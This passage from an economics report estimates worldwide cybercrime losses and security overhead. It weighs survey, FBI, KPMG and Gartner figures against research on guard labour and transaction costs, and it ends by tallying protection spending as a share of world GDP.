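The summary rounds individual losses to $200 billion, so the $500 billion total depends on the 30% figure. Using the listed input instead would raise the total by almost half. The higher total would still be within the 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion given by Lukosiute and colleagues, but a 14% rise in cybercrime, rather than 20%, would then add $100 billion a year.

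Both percentages come from complaints to the FBI. The six crimes made up about 30% of complaints about crimes against individuals in 2019 and 14% in 2024. Their share fell largely because other crimes grew, especially cryptocurrency investment scams. The 30% share matches the survey's period, so it gives losses for about 2020, in 2024 prices. The 14% share gives an estimate for 2024, if the six crimes still cost each adult about as much as they did then. In that case the larger figure, which uses the 14% share, better reflects recent losses.

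Both figures are also shares of complaints, not of money lost. Investment scams usually take far more from each victim than an undelivered parcel does, so the six crimes' share of losses may be even lower than 14%. But people may be less likely to report an undelivered parcel, in which case the six crimes make up a larger share of actual crimes than of complaints.

The estimate also depends heavily on a few survey answers. About $38 of the $49 average loss per adult comes from bank and card fraud, which affected 1.08% of adults, or roughly 108 respondents. Their answers produce more than three-quarters of the worldwide estimate. A single respondent who wrongly claimed to have lost $1 million would add $100 to the average loss per adult, tripling it. Anderson and colleagues called an older estimate of identity-theft losses "extremely suspect" because such surveys use small samples and handle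 extreme answers badly.

Victims may also report a loss before their bank refunds them, but a refund only moves the loss to the bank. The total falls only if someone recovers the money from the criminal.

### Defence spending and the total

The third component is spending on defence. The market research companies Gartner, IDC and Forrester put worldwide cybersecurity spending in 2024 at $193 billion, $244 billion and $155 billion, respectively. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint. Some of this money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business estimate already includes, so they count only half of the $200 billion as defence. They say they have no data on the real split.

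Adding $200 billion for individuals, $200 billion for businesses and $100 billion for defence gives $500 billion. The 90% range is a judgement about how wrong the inputs might be, not a calculated result. An outline earlier in the document gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion, and the 14% figure would be above that range.

### Scaling up complaints to the FBI

A much shorter calculation gives a similar total. Lukosiute and colleagues start from the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, apply the tenfold correction for unreported losses, and multiply by 3.8 to scale from US to world GDP. The result is about $630 billion, but it would be about $70 billion if victims reported 90% of losses rather than 10%. They have low to moderate confidence in this method.

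Multiplying by 10 probably overstates the total, because victims who don't report seem to lose less than those who do. Of nearly 860,000 complaints to the FBI in 2024, about 256,000 involved a loss, averaging about $65,000. In the 2020 survey, the average loss per incident was less than $1,000. The survey also implies more than 13 million incidents a year among US adults, about 50 times the number of complaints with a loss. The survey and the complaints cover different crimes and years, but they suggest that most unreported crimes are small. Complaints to the FBI may therefore cover only a small share of incidents but a much larger share of losses.

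The figure may also be too high for two smaller reasons. About 15% of complaints gave an address outside the United States, but the method scales up all losses as if they were American. If those complaints account for 15% of the losses, removing them lowers the result to about $535 billion. Police also recover some of the money. The FBI's recovery team has frozen or retrieved roughly 70% of the funds in certain cases where criminals used email to trick companies into sending payments, though these are a small part of the total.

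The figure could also be too low, because it mostly covers direct losses. The complaint data leave out the cost of restoring systems after a ransomware attack, for example, and all spending on defence. Some victims never discover the crime, and companies that fear bad publicity have a reason to keep quiet about even large losses.

The FBI figure covers direct losses, so it should be compared with the direct losses in the $500 billion estimate, which are about $275 billion ($200 billion for individuals and $75 billion for businesses). The FBI data would give the same total if victims reported about 23% of the money they lose. That is plausible if larger losses are more likely to be reported, so the two methods conflict less than the gap between $630 billion and $275 billion suggests.

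### Two very different figures for Britain

A collection of studies that DSIT published in November 2025, *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK*, estimates that significant attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. That is 18 times the roughly £0.8 billion implied by the department's own breaches survey (1.43 million businesses × 43% × 16% × £8,260).

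The £14.7 billion estimate comes from *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*, by the consultancy KPMG (2025). KPMG uses the 2024 edition of the breaches survey to estimate how many firms suffer a significant attack, meaning one that has a harmful outcome and costs more than £500. It then multiplies the number of firms in each size group by an average cost per attack.

| Firm size | Firms attacked in a year | Average cost per attack | Total |
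|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (0–9 employees) | 70,242 | £152,766 | £10.7 billion |
| Small (10–49) | 10,357 | £236,832 | £2.5 billion |
| Medium (50–249) | 2,880 | £216,818 | £0.6 billion |
| Large (250 or more) | 1,229 | £712,349 | £0.9 billion |
| All | 84,708 | £173,000 | £14.7 billion |

The gap comes entirely from the cost per attack, which is 21 times higher in KPMG's model. The simple calculation from the 2025 survey implies about 98,000 affected businesses, which is more than KPMG's figure of 85,000.

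KPMG rejected the survey's cost figures for two main reasons. A random sample will probably miss the few disastrous attacks that make up much of the total, and the person answering often doesn't know what an attack cost, since many firms don't track it. The median cost of the worst incident in the 2024 survey was only £500, which KPMG considered far too low compared with insurance claims and published losses.

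KPMG instead used a 2022 study by the research company Cyentia. The study's cost figures come from about 1,800 incidents in a commercial database called Advisen, which RAND's third model also uses. About three-quarters of the organisations in Cyentia's sample are in the United States. KPMG argues that British costs should be similar, because the two economies are alike and use much of the same software.

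The bigger problem, as with RAND's model, is that the database over-represents expensive attacks. It rarely includes an attack on a tiny business unless the attack was unusually serious. KPMG applies the average cost of these recorded attacks to every British firm that lost more than £500.

The result is hard to believe for the smallest firms, which make up almost three-quarters of the total. In its cost calculations, KPMG defines a micro firm as one with a turnover of up to £650,000. An average loss of £152,766 is at least 23% of such a firm's turnover, about 60 times the median share in CISA's review. Small firms do tend to lose a larger share than big ones. But if 70,000 micro firms a year lost a quarter or more of their turnover to cyberattacks, the effects would probably be visible in business failures.

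KPMG's method also makes the total too low because it uses the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values. Suppose three attacks cost £1,000, £10,000 and £1 million. The ordinary average is £337,000 and the geometric mean is about £21,500. The geometric mean better describes a typical attack, but a total has to be calculated from the ordinary average. Multiplying the geometric mean by three gives less than £65,000, when the attacks actually cost just over £1 million.

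KPMG says its average of about £98,000 for the education sector agrees with confidential UK Department for Education data on attacks on state schools. The data come from a scheme that schools use in place of commercial insurance, so they may mostly cover attacks serious enough to claim for.

A reasonable estimate probably lies between the two figures. Replacing only KPMG's cost for micro firms with the survey's £8,260 reduces KPMG's total to about £4.5 billion, or 0.15% of GDP. Applying Lukosiute and colleagues' allowance for repeated incidents to the survey gives £2.4 billion for businesses alone. Neither adjustment fixes every problem, but both results are less than a third of £14.7 billion.

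Scaling KPMG's figure up by GDP gives almost $600 billion a year for businesses worldwide. Using that in place of the $200 billion used by Lukosiute and colleagues would raise their total to about $900 billion. So even with KPMG's high estimate, the total is in the hundreds of billions, far below $10.5 trillion.

Stolen designs and trade secrets don't change this conclusion much. A separate study in the DSIT collection estimates that they cost Britain between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024. The top of that range is well under half of Detica's £21 billion, and would be about $330 billion worldwide if scaled up by GDP. DSIT warns against adding up the figures in the collection because the studies use different methods, so these figures are only a check on the order of magnitude.

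### From one country to the world

Most of these worldwide totals rely on GDP scaling, which assumes that if cybercrime costs 0.2% of GDP in one country, it costs 0.2% everywhere. This is somewhat reasonable because richer countries have more to steal, but there is evidence that countries of similar wealth have very different losses.

Scaling up from British losses may exaggerate the total, because Britain has unusually high fraud. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2010 survey by the EU's statistical office in which Britain ranked first among 27 countries for payment card fraud and second for losses to phishing. Russia's losses, by contrast, may be unusually low. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a finding by the Russian security company Kaspersky that ransomware is less common in Russia and neighbouring countries than elsewhere, probably because many of the gangs are based there.

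The European and Australian surveys that Clayton mentions show how much a global estimate can depend on the country surveyed. In a country with output of €35,000 per person, losses of €10 per person are about 0.03% of GDP, a rate that gives about $30 billion a year when applied to the whole world. The US survey, with the 30% coverage figure, gives roughly $210 billion. Both estimates come from surveys of individuals in rich economies.

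The multiplier also varies. Anderson and colleagues multiply British figures by 20 to estimate global costs, while Lukosiute and colleagues multiply by 32. From the same British figure, the second method gives a global estimate 60% higher.

Agreement between the totals is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them share an assumption. One way to check them without scaling by GDP is to estimate what criminals earn. In parts of Southeast Asia, gangs hold trafficked people in compounds and force them to run online scams. The United Nations estimates that criminal networks earn $27 billion to $37 billion a year from online fraud, based on the workforce of these compounds in ten countries. The United States Institute of Peace estimates about $64 billion a year worldwide, based on 500,000 workers each bringing in $350 a day.

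Lukosiute and colleagues made their own estimates from escaped workers' accounts. Multiplying reported monthly quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 by 370,000 to 500,000 workers gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year. They think this is much too high, since the quotas may be threats, and few workers may meet them. They also reasoned that a gang would not sell or release a worker for less than it expected to earn from them, so the reported ransoms and sale prices imply at most $35 billion. Their best guess is between $35 billion and $111 billion.

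This range covers only one part of online fraud, and nobody knows what share of the world's scammers work in such compounds. But it makes $30 billion look too low for all losses to individuals worldwide, and it is consistent with an estimate of $200 billion or $440 billion.

### How much of the $500 billion is security overhead

More than half of the $500 billion is direct loss, which isn't security overhead. The remaining $225 billion or so, about 0.2% of world GDP, is about $125 billion in response costs and $100 billion in defence costs. Some of the response costs are compensation and fines, which aren't overhead either, so the total overhead is somewhat below $225 billion.

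Correcting the individual losses from $200 billion to $440 billion would leave this $225 billion overhead unchanged, because the correction affects only stolen money. The split of cybersecurity spending between defence and clean-up also has a limited effect. If defence took three-quarters of that $200 billion in spending instead of half, the overhead would rise by only $50 billion, to about 0.24% of world GDP.

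The larger uncertainty is what the defence figure leaves out. It counts only the revenue of companies that sell cybersecurity products and services, so it excludes a bank's own fraud investigators and compliance staff, the police, and the time customers spend proving who they are.

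## The case that protection takes a far larger share of work

Some economists count workers instead of sales or losses, so they include police and in-house staff who aren't counted in cybersecurity revenue. One estimate is that about a quarter of the US labour force works to uphold property and authority. Another is that more than half of US national product is spent on making and enforcing exchanges. Both totals include a great deal that has nothing to do with theft.

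### Guard labour

In 1905 the economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote that people either produce goods or try to appropriate goods that others have produced. In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) add a third activity, preventing such appropriation, and use the term guard labour for everyone whose role is to uphold existing claims rather than to produce.

Bowles and Jayadev take their categories from a model of an economy in which employers can't write a contract that specifies how hard people work. Employers instead pay supervisors to watch workers, and they dismiss those who slack. Dismissal is only a threat if finding another job takes time, so the system depends on some people being unemployed. Unemployment also leads to more theft, and the government taxes profits to pay for police, prisons and an army. This is why Bowles and Jayadev count prisoners and the unemployed, even though neither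 group guards anything.

| Group | Who it includes | Share of US labour force, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Employees with authority over other workers | 15.7% |
| Unemployed | Job seekers and people who have given up looking | 4.8% |
| Guards | Police, court and prison staff, private security | 3.3% |
| Military | Armed forces, civilian defence staff, arms makers | 1.5% |
| Prisoners | | 0.8% |
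| Total | | 26.1% |

The total for 1890 was 6.0%, so the share rose more than fourfold. In a 2014 *New York Times* article, quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, the two economists put the rise at fivefold. They also wanted to count the makers of locks, security systems and privately owned guns, but had no data on them.

### What happens when groups are left out

Supervisors and the unemployed make up almost four-fifths of the 2002 total, and removing them changes both the level and the trend.

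| Groups counted | 1890 | 2002 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6.0% | 26.1% | 4.4 times |
| Without supervisors | 5.2% | 10.4% | 2 times |
| Without the unemployed | 1.8% | 21.3% | 12 times |
| Without supervisors or the unemployed | 1.0% | 5.6% | 5.6 times |

Leaving out the military lowers the 2002 total only to 24.6%. But in 1966, during the Vietnam War, the military's share was 5.4%, so leaving it out cuts that year's total from 20.9% to 15.5%.

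The supervisor figures are the weakest part of the series. Supervisors rose from 1.4% of the labour force in 1929 to 9.8% in 1948, which accounts for about 40% of the increase in guard labour since 1890. But the source changed between those years. Bowles and Jayadev used the census category of managers and administrators for the period before the Second World War, and a government catalogue of more than a thousand jobs for most later years.

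A separate count in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970* (Wallis and North, 1986) has no such jump. It puts managers and business owners at 7.3% of workers in 1930 and 8.8% in 1950. This category includes shopkeepers who supervised nobody, so the two series aren't equivalent, but much of the jump in the other series probably comes from the change in classification.

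The number of supervisors also depends on what counts as supervising. In a 1980 survey cited by Bowles and Jayadev, 19.7% of the US labour force decided the tasks, tools or pace of work of more than one subordinate. Only 10.6% did this and could also affect their subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 11.1 million management jobs among 155.5 million US jobs in May 2025, or about 7%. That survey excludes the self-employed and lists many first-line supervisors under their own trades rather than as managers.

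Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that foremen solve technical problems as well as watch workers. They found that richer countries tend to have more supervisors per unemployed person, and suggest this may be partly because supervisors train staff and help with skilled work.

Some supervision serves only to control workers, though. In the 1980s, US trucking companies installed recorders that logged each truck's speed and idle time. The companies could read the data only after the trip, so they couldn't use it to direct drivers on the road. Drivers slowed down, which saved their employers money, and companies with their own fleets won business from drivers who owned their trucks. Yet a driver who takes long breaks isn't stealing in the ordinary sense, so even this kind of monitoring is mostly outside security overhead.

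### The link with inequality

Bowles and Jayadev compared 17 advanced economies and found that guard labour ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States. Among the smaller group of countries with comparable income data, the correlation between guard labour and income inequality was 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

This comparison leaves out police and private guards, because the data were not available for every country. The correlation comes almost entirely from supervisors, who made up 4.4% of the labour force in Sweden and about three times that share in the United States. It is therefore evidence about how companies manage their staff, but gives little evidence about protection against theft. Bowles and Jayadev also warn that the correlation doesn't show that inequality causes guard labour. They add that some of the gap between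 countries may reflect different habits. For example, an American kept awake by a noisy party may be more likely than a Swiss person to call the police rather than the neighbour.

Their 2014 article used a narrower measure, the number of "protective service workers" per 10,000 workers in 16 countries. The United States again ranked first for both guards and inequality, according to *Security Guards Now Outnumber High School Teachers* (2014), a post on the sociology site The Society Pages. Adding the armed forces, civilian military staff and weapons makers brought the US total to 5.2 million people in 2011, or about 3.4% of the labour force. That is roughly an eighth of the share in the 2004 count.

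The Quartz article *Is US inequality shown by the number of people who earn their…* objected that protective service occupations include firefighters, detectives and animal-control officers, and that private security guards are only about a third of the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does include firefighters in the official category, but they are not among the 14 occupations that The Society Pages lists for the 2014 measure. Detectives are on that list, and they belong in a count of protection because they investigate theft and fraud. The list also includes game wardens and parking enforcement workers, but there were only about 14,000 of them in May 2021, according to the Bureau.

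Quartz's stronger point about causes is that affluence could increase the number of guards without any change in inequality. Casinos hire surveillance staff because more people can afford to gamble, and a rich country can pay for more criminal investigators. Kufenko and Geloso (2017), in *Inequality and guard labor, or prohibition and guard labor?*, argue that the war on drugs is another cause because it weakens institutions and trust, so businesses spend more on supervising workers and protecting themselves. They see this as an addition to the inequality explanation, and both could be true.

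Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, found that guard labour rose from 19.5% of the US labour force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. They also compared commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, which avoids some of the differences in law and record-keeping that complicate international comparisons. Guard labour's share was higher in zones with more income inequality, fewer union members and more racial animosity. Where the share of supervisors increased, other workers' wages fell.

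The highest estimate of guard labour, 29.4%, does not measure security overhead, because Petach and Wilson define guard labour as occupations devoted to "labor extraction", meaning getting work out of employees. The fall in wages fits that definition, since employers who watch staff closely have less need to pay them well to keep them working hard.

### The transaction sector

Wallis and North tried to measure transaction costs, the costs of making exchanges rather than goods. For a house buyer, these are the costs that the seller never receives, such as legal fees and the time spent looking at other houses. Wallis and North could measure only the costs that people pay for, so they counted things like the legal fees but not the buyer's time.

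Their estimate has three parts:

1. All the resources used by industries whose main business is exchange, which are wholesale and retail trade, finance, insurance and real estate.
2. In other private industries, the wages of people who mainly buy, sell, coordinate or monitor, such as managers, clerks, sales staff, accountants, lawyers and guards.
3. In government, all spending on defence, police, the post and general administration, plus the wages of similar staff in other programmes.

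The total rose from 26.1% of gross national product in 1870 to 54.7% in 1970. A more cautious version, which treats the government like any other employer, gives a rise from 24.2% to 46.7%.

| Component | Share of GNP, 1970 |
|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade | 18.3% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 12.2% |
| Transaction staff in other private industries | 10.4% |
| Defence, foreign affairs and veterans | 9.1% |
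| Police and prisons | 0.5% |
| Other government | 4.4% |

These are not shares of value added, because the figure for banks includes what they buy from other industries. If a paper mill sells to a bank, the wages of the mill's clerks can count twice.

The upward trend also depends on which occupations go into the total. Wallis and North found that transaction occupations grew from 15% of the labour force in 1900 to 38% in 1970. In a comment published with their paper, the economist Lance Davis counted farmers as managers, since they ran their own businesses, and left out clerks. On his count, the share fell from 32% to 22% over the same period.

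Davis also pointed out that specialisation can look like growth. A farmer who spends a third of his time managing appears in the census as a farmer. If three such farms merge under one full-time manager, the census records a new manager, although the amount of managing may be the same. Similarly, a shopkeeper who watches for thieves while serving customers counts as a retailer, but a guard who takes over the watching counts as guard labour. Bowles and Jayadev make a similar point about the distant past, when gossip and shunning did some of the work that police do now.

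### Separating protection from management and trade

Wallis and North were unsure whether protection against theft belonged in their measure of transaction costs. They imagine a castaway who builds a house on a desert island and fits a lock to keep out a clever monkey. The lock protects his property, but he hasn't exchanged anything with anyone. They then move the house to Manhattan and ask whether the lock has become a transaction cost. They say they don't know, but they include police and guards because leaving them out felt wrong.

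Counting police and guards as transaction workers made little difference to the total. In 1970 there were 747,000 of them among 30.2 million transaction workers, and they made up 0.9% of the labour force. Government spending on police and prisons rose from 0.2% of GNP in 1902 to 0.5% in 1970. Bowles and Jayadev classify 3.3% of the labour force as guards in 2002, which is higher partly because it includes court and prison staff.

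That 3.3% is the part of these large totals closest to security overhead, but it includes police officers directing traffic and prison staff guarding people convicted of crimes unrelated to theft. It also misses protective work done by people with other job titles. Wallis and North treat the cost of establishing a buyer's or seller's credibility as a transaction cost, and bank clerks, title insurers and inspectors do much of that work. The census classifies a clerk the same way whether she spends one hour a day checking identities or six.

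A share of the labour force also differs from a share of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put average pay in May 2021 at $53,420 in protective service occupations and $58,260 across all jobs. Wages and benefits are only a little over half of GDP. On those proportions, 3.3% of the labour force would cost somewhat under 2% of GDP, before adding equipment and buildings.

### What counting workers adds

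Even this narrow count is much larger than the cybersecurity market, whose worldwide revenue is roughly 0.2% of world GDP. Most of the difference is labour that doesn't appear in security vendors' accounts. Just over half of the guards in the 2002 count were public employees, and private guards may work directly for the shop or factory they protect. About 2.85 million Americans, including firefighters, worked full time in protective service occupations in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Employed full time*.

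The counts also go back more than a century, while the cybercrime estimates cover little more than a decade. The private share of guards rose from 28% in 1890 to 47% in 2002, so a researcher who looked only at police budgets would miss a growing part of the work.

The long series are also evidence that an economy can grow while devoting a large share of its resources to enforcement and exchange. US output per person rose roughly sixfold between 1870 and 1970, while the transaction sector's share doubled. Wallis and North think the two are connected, because people in a large economy trade with strangers and so need more contracts, checks and intermediaries than people who deal with their neighbours. In their view, this spending makes specialisation possible. Davis replied that they had offered no evidence that growth required a larger transaction sector.

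Bowles and Jayadev wouldn't expect guard labour to have any particular relationship with growth. In their model the government sets taxes and employment at the levels that make owners' wealth grow fastest, and near that point a little more or less protection hardly affects that growth. But they expect countries whose institutions need fewer people to uphold them to have an advantage, because more people are free to produce things.

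The growth record is reassuring mainly about management and trade, which make up most of both totals. Protection in the narrower sense took only a few per cent of US labour throughout, so we can't tell from the record how an economy would fare if guarding against theft alone took a tenth of its labour.

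## Adding up the overhead for a whole economy

Estimating the whole overhead means adding up several kinds of spending from different sources, because a count of guards leaves out security software, and security companies' sales leave out the staff whom banks and shops employ themselves. For the world in 2026, protection against online theft, fraud and intrusion costs about 0.65% of GDP (range 0.3% to 1.2%). Police, locks, guards and other protection against ordinary theft and fraud add roughly another 0.7%, though much of both figures rests on guesses.

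The percentages assume world GDP of $120 trillion in 2026, which is the 2025 figure of $114 trillion plus 5%.

### Security products and services

The largest single item is worldwide spending on information security. Software Strategies Blog's *Only 16% govern third-party AI* reproduces a September 2026 forecast by the market research company Gartner, which puts it at $247.5 billion in 2026 and $276.1 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 0.2% of world GDP. Gartner expects growth to slow every year from a peak of 13.6% in 2026 to 9.9% in 2030, when spending would reach $372.8 billion. If world GDP keeps growing by 5% a year, spending in 2030 would be about 0.26% of GDP.

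Gartner sells its research to companies that buy and sell security products, so it has some interest in a growing market. Its totals are also estimates, which it revises. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) put that year's spending at $183.9 billion. A year later, Gartner (2025) raised the 2024 figure to $193 billion.

The estimate depends more on what is counted as part of the market than on these revisions. For 2024, Forrester's estimate was about 20% below Gartner's and IDC's was about 26% above it. If the same gaps hold in 2026, the low estimate is $200 billion, the central one is Gartner's figure, rounded to $250 billion, and the high one is $310 billion.

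Gartner's total already includes some of its other figures. Gartner expects sales of "AI-amplified" security products to rise from $49 billion in 2026 to $204 billion in 2030, but it warns that these are a subset of security spending, according to Software Strategies Blog. The total also includes spending on products that protect AI systems themselves, which Gartner (2026) expects to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027.

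The share of GDP spent on security varies a lot between countries. Gartner (2026) expects Australian organisations to spend more than AU$7.5 billion in 2026, or about 0.26% of Australia's GDP. It expects $3.4 billion for India, or about 0.08%. Applying Australia's share to India's GDP would therefore overstate India's spending about threefold.

Gartner's total also includes work done after an attack, so Lukosiute and colleagues counted only half of such spending as defence. This sum can include Gartner's full total, as long as no other line also counts the response work.

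Subtracting half was probably too much. Spending on outside investigators and repair crews would mostly fall under services, which make up $101.7 billion, or 37%, of the 2027 total. Services also include $31.7 billion of consulting, as well as monitoring of customers' networks for intruders. In the survey described next, Canadian businesses attributed only about a tenth of their cybersecurity spending to recovery. If the same were true of Gartner's total, Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of defence costs would be about $180 billion instead of $100 billion. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a company that buys a better system after an attack might record it as prevention.

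### Security staff inside businesses

Gartner's total covers software, services and network security, but not the wages of customers' own security staff. The best official data on these wages come from Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024). Unlike most sources on this subject, the agency has nothing to sell. It surveyed 12,462 enterprises with at least 10 employees, and 71% responded.

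| Canadian business spending, 2023 | C$ billion |
|---|---|
| Salaries of staff who prevent or detect incidents | 3.8 |
| Security software | 2.9 |
| Consultants and contractors | 1.9 |
| Other prevention and detection | 2.4 |
| All prevention and detection | 11.0 |
| Recovery from incidents | 1.2 |

Altogether this is C$12.2 billion, or about 0.42% of Canada's GDP. The true share is higher, because the survey leaves out public administration and the smallest businesses. Excluding salaries, prevention and detection cost C$7.2 billion, or 0.25% of GDP. That is close to Gartner's share for Australia, a similarly rich country, so the market researchers' figures are probably roughly right.

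Canadian businesses spent 53 cents on their own staff for every dollar they spent on other kinds of prevention. Applying that ratio to Gartner's $250 billion gives about $130 billion for in-house staff worldwide. Canada may not be typical, so the low case applies half its ratio to the smaller market estimate, which gives $50 billion. The high case compares salaries with spending on software and consultants alone, a ratio of 0.79, and applies that to the larger market estimate, which gives $245 billion.

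Statistics Canada measured the Canadian spending, but extending that figure to the world is guesswork. The measurement itself also depends on judgment. In a small company, the person who installs security updates also fixes the printers, and someone has to decide how much of her salary counts as security.

Spending also moves between this line and the previous one. Among Canadian businesses without cybersecurity employees, 47% said they used consultants or contractors instead. When a company replaces an employee with a contractor, Gartner's total rises and the wage bill falls, but the overhead may not change.

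Canada's C$1.2 billion of recovery spending is about 0.04% of its GDP. The same share of world GDP would be $50 billion. Some recovery spending goes to security companies and is already in Gartner's total, so the middle case adds only half, $25 billion. The low case adds nothing, and the high case uses the $125 billion of response costs that Lukosiute and colleagues derived from the British survey.

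### Compliance, identity checks and payment fraud

Financial-crime compliance may be the second-largest item, and its size is among the least certain. Statisticians count the work as part of banking. Companies that sell compliance software publish estimates of the cost, but they benefit when it looks high.

Finance and insurance produce roughly 6% of world output, or $7.2 trillion. If 3% of that goes on compliance and identity checks, the cost is about $215 billion. The 3% is a guess; at 1% the cost is about $70 billion, and at 5% it is $360 billion. The total in this rough calculation depends heavily on that share, because each percentage point adds more than policing, insurance and payment-fraud prevention put together.

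It is also unclear how much of this cost counts as security overhead. A passport check that stops an impostor also helps the bank enforce sanctions and detect drug money. If half the cost were for those other purposes, the middle figure would fall by about $107 billion, or 0.09% of world GDP.

Identity checks also happen outside finance, such as when someone rents a flat or replaces a lost phone card. Gartner's total already includes the software that companies use to manage logins and access, at $25.5 billion in 2027. No line in the ledger includes the time clerks spend on these checks, so the ledger understates their cost.

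Anderson and colleagues estimated that banks and shops spent $3.4 billion a year on their own defences against payment fraud around 2010. If that had grown only in line with world GDP, it would now be about $6 billion, but online shopping has grown much faster. Online retail sales are now roughly $6 trillion a year, so if sellers and their banks spend 0.5% to 1% of that on screening payments, the cost is $30 billion to $60 billion. These percentages are also guesses.

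Some of this money may be counted twice. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner found that between 40% and 70% of chief information security officers are now accountable for each of six neighbouring areas, including fraud prevention. A bank that puts its fraud analysts in the security department may report their wages as cybersecurity salaries, while another bank may class its fraud analysts as compliance staff.

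### Police and insurance

Policing cybercrime adds little to the total. Anderson and colleagues estimated that it cost about $400 million a year worldwide. They wanted police to receive more money, so a low estimate helped their argument, but even a large error would barely change the total. If spending has grown tenfold since their estimate, it is now $4 billion a year, or 0.003% of world GDP. The low and high cases are $1 billion and $10 billion.

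Statistics Canada found that 22% of Canadian businesses had cyber insurance in 2023, up from 16% in 2021. Only the insurers' running costs count as overhead. If worldwide premiums are about $15 billion a year and insurers spend a third of that on sales, underwriting and administration, the overhead is about $5 billion. Doubling the premiums would make it $10 billion. Part of the premium often pays for outside experts after an attack, and Gartner's total may already include that spending.

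### Users' time

When staff spend working time on passwords, codes and blocked accounts, their employers pay for that time, and the economy loses what the workers would otherwise have produced.

One minute in an eight-hour day is 0.21% of working time. Wages are roughly half of world GDP, or $60 trillion, and perhaps half of those wages go to people who work at computers. One minute a day of their time is then worth about $60 billion a year, two minutes $125 billion and five minutes $310 billion. The middle case uses two minutes, a guess that should be easy to improve because a company could measure the time from its own login records.

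Unpaid time could cost even more. If 5 billion people each spend two minutes a day on security steps at home, that is about 61 billion hours a year. At $4 an hour, that time is worth $243 billion, about as much as the entire security market. The total below leaves it out because GDP doesn't count unpaid time.

### The total for online protection

| Line ($ billion, 2026) | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
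|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security products and services | 200 | 250 | 310 | Market research |
| In-house security staff | 50 | 130 | 245 | Canadian survey, scaled up |
| Other clean-up costs | 0 | 25 | 125 | Business surveys, scaled up |
| Compliance and identity checks in finance | 70 | 215 | 360 | Guess |
| Payment-fraud prevention | 6 | 30 | 60 | Old estimate and guess |
| Policing of cybercrime | 1 | 4 | 10 | Old estimate, scaled up |
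| Insurers' running costs | 3 | 5 | 10 | Guess |
| Paid time spent on security steps | 60 | 125 | 310 | Guess |
| **Total** | **390** | **784** | **1,430** | |
| **Share of world GDP** | **0.33%** | **0.65%** | **1.19%** | |

The shares are the totals divided by $120 trillion. The middle total is about three times Gartner's figure. The range is probably wider than it needs to be, because the low total is right only if every line is low at once, and the high total only if every line is high.

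The first three lines, which rest on market research or surveys, add up to $405 billion in the middle case, or 0.34% of world GDP. The other five lines make up nearly half of the total. Someone who doubts them could reasonably use 0.34% instead, but that figure counts the cost of bank compliance as zero.

### How a statistical office would do it

A statistical office would build a satellite account, which regroups the national accounts around one theme. These already exist for tourism and health. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *The satellite accounts* explains that they can also use a different concept from the main accounts and include non-monetary data.

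The US space economy shows why double counting matters. In 2021 its gross output, the total sales of everything in the account, was $211.6 billion, while its contribution to GDP was $129.9 billion. Gross output is larger partly because it includes a rocket engine twice, once on its own and again as part of the finished rocket. Dividing gross output by US GDP would give about 0.9%, but the industry's share of GDP was just under 0.6%.

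If security companies had the same ratio of value added to sales, Gartner's $247.5 billion would correspond to about $152 billion of value added, or 0.13% of world GDP. That would be the right measure of the security industry's size, but it would understate security overhead, because the electricity and office space that security companies buy are also resources devoted to protection. Customer spending is a better measure of overhead. Gartner counts spending by end users, which avoids most double counting, although a monitoring company's software may be counted once when the company buys it and again in the fee it charges customers.

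The European Commission's *Satellite Accounts*, a chapter of the EU's manual on national accounts, sets out how to design an account around a purpose. For security, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Define what counts as protection against theft, fraud and intrusion.
2. Choose the relevant products, such as alarms, security software and fraud screening, and decide which investment and transfers to include.
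3. Take what the national accounts already record about these products.
4. Add other sources, such as business surveys and police budgets, and fit everything into one set of tables.

The result would include national expenditure, the total that households, businesses and government spend on the chosen products. This figure can include services that a company provides to itself, such as a supermarket's own guards. The manual cites transport accounts as a precedent, because they count a company's own lorries as a transport service. Accounts of household production count unpaid work, so a statistical office could also include users' time if it changed the definition of output.

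Business spending would be the hardest part to add up. The international classification of government spending has a heading for public order and safety. The matching classification for companies has headings for research, marketing, environmental protection and staff development, but none for security. A company can report its spending under every official heading without revealing how much goes to security.

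Producing satellite accounts can also put significant strain on a statistical office's resources, according to a review that Statistics Canada led for European and UN statisticians.

### The Dutch security account

No statistical office appears to publish an account of security overhead as defined here, or one for cybersecurity alone. The closest equivalent is the "security care accounts" that the Dutch national statistics office developed in the 2000s. The European manual lists safety accounts of this kind as an established type.

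Statistics Netherlands designed its security accounts to show who pays for security, who receives the money and what activities it buys. The accounts cover crime and public nuisance. In an early version, the police made up 37% of spending and the prison service 15%, while more than a quarter of spending took place in businesses. Prevention was the largest activity, at 36%.

| Year | Dutch spending on security | Share of GDP or GNP |
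|---|---|---|
| 2009 | €12.5 billion | 2.2% |
| 2012 | €13 billion | |
| 2014 | €13 billion | |
| 2024 | €21.5 billion | 1.9% |

Statistics Netherlands published the 2009 figures in *Amount spent on security care significantly higher* (2011) and the 2012 figure in *Security costs 780 euros per person*. *Veiligheidsmaatregelen kost 750 euro per Nederlander* (2015), an article in the Dutch trade magazine Security Management, reports the office's figures for 2014. That year, households spent about €1 billion, mostly on things like locks, lighting and alarms, and businesses spent about €1.8 billion.

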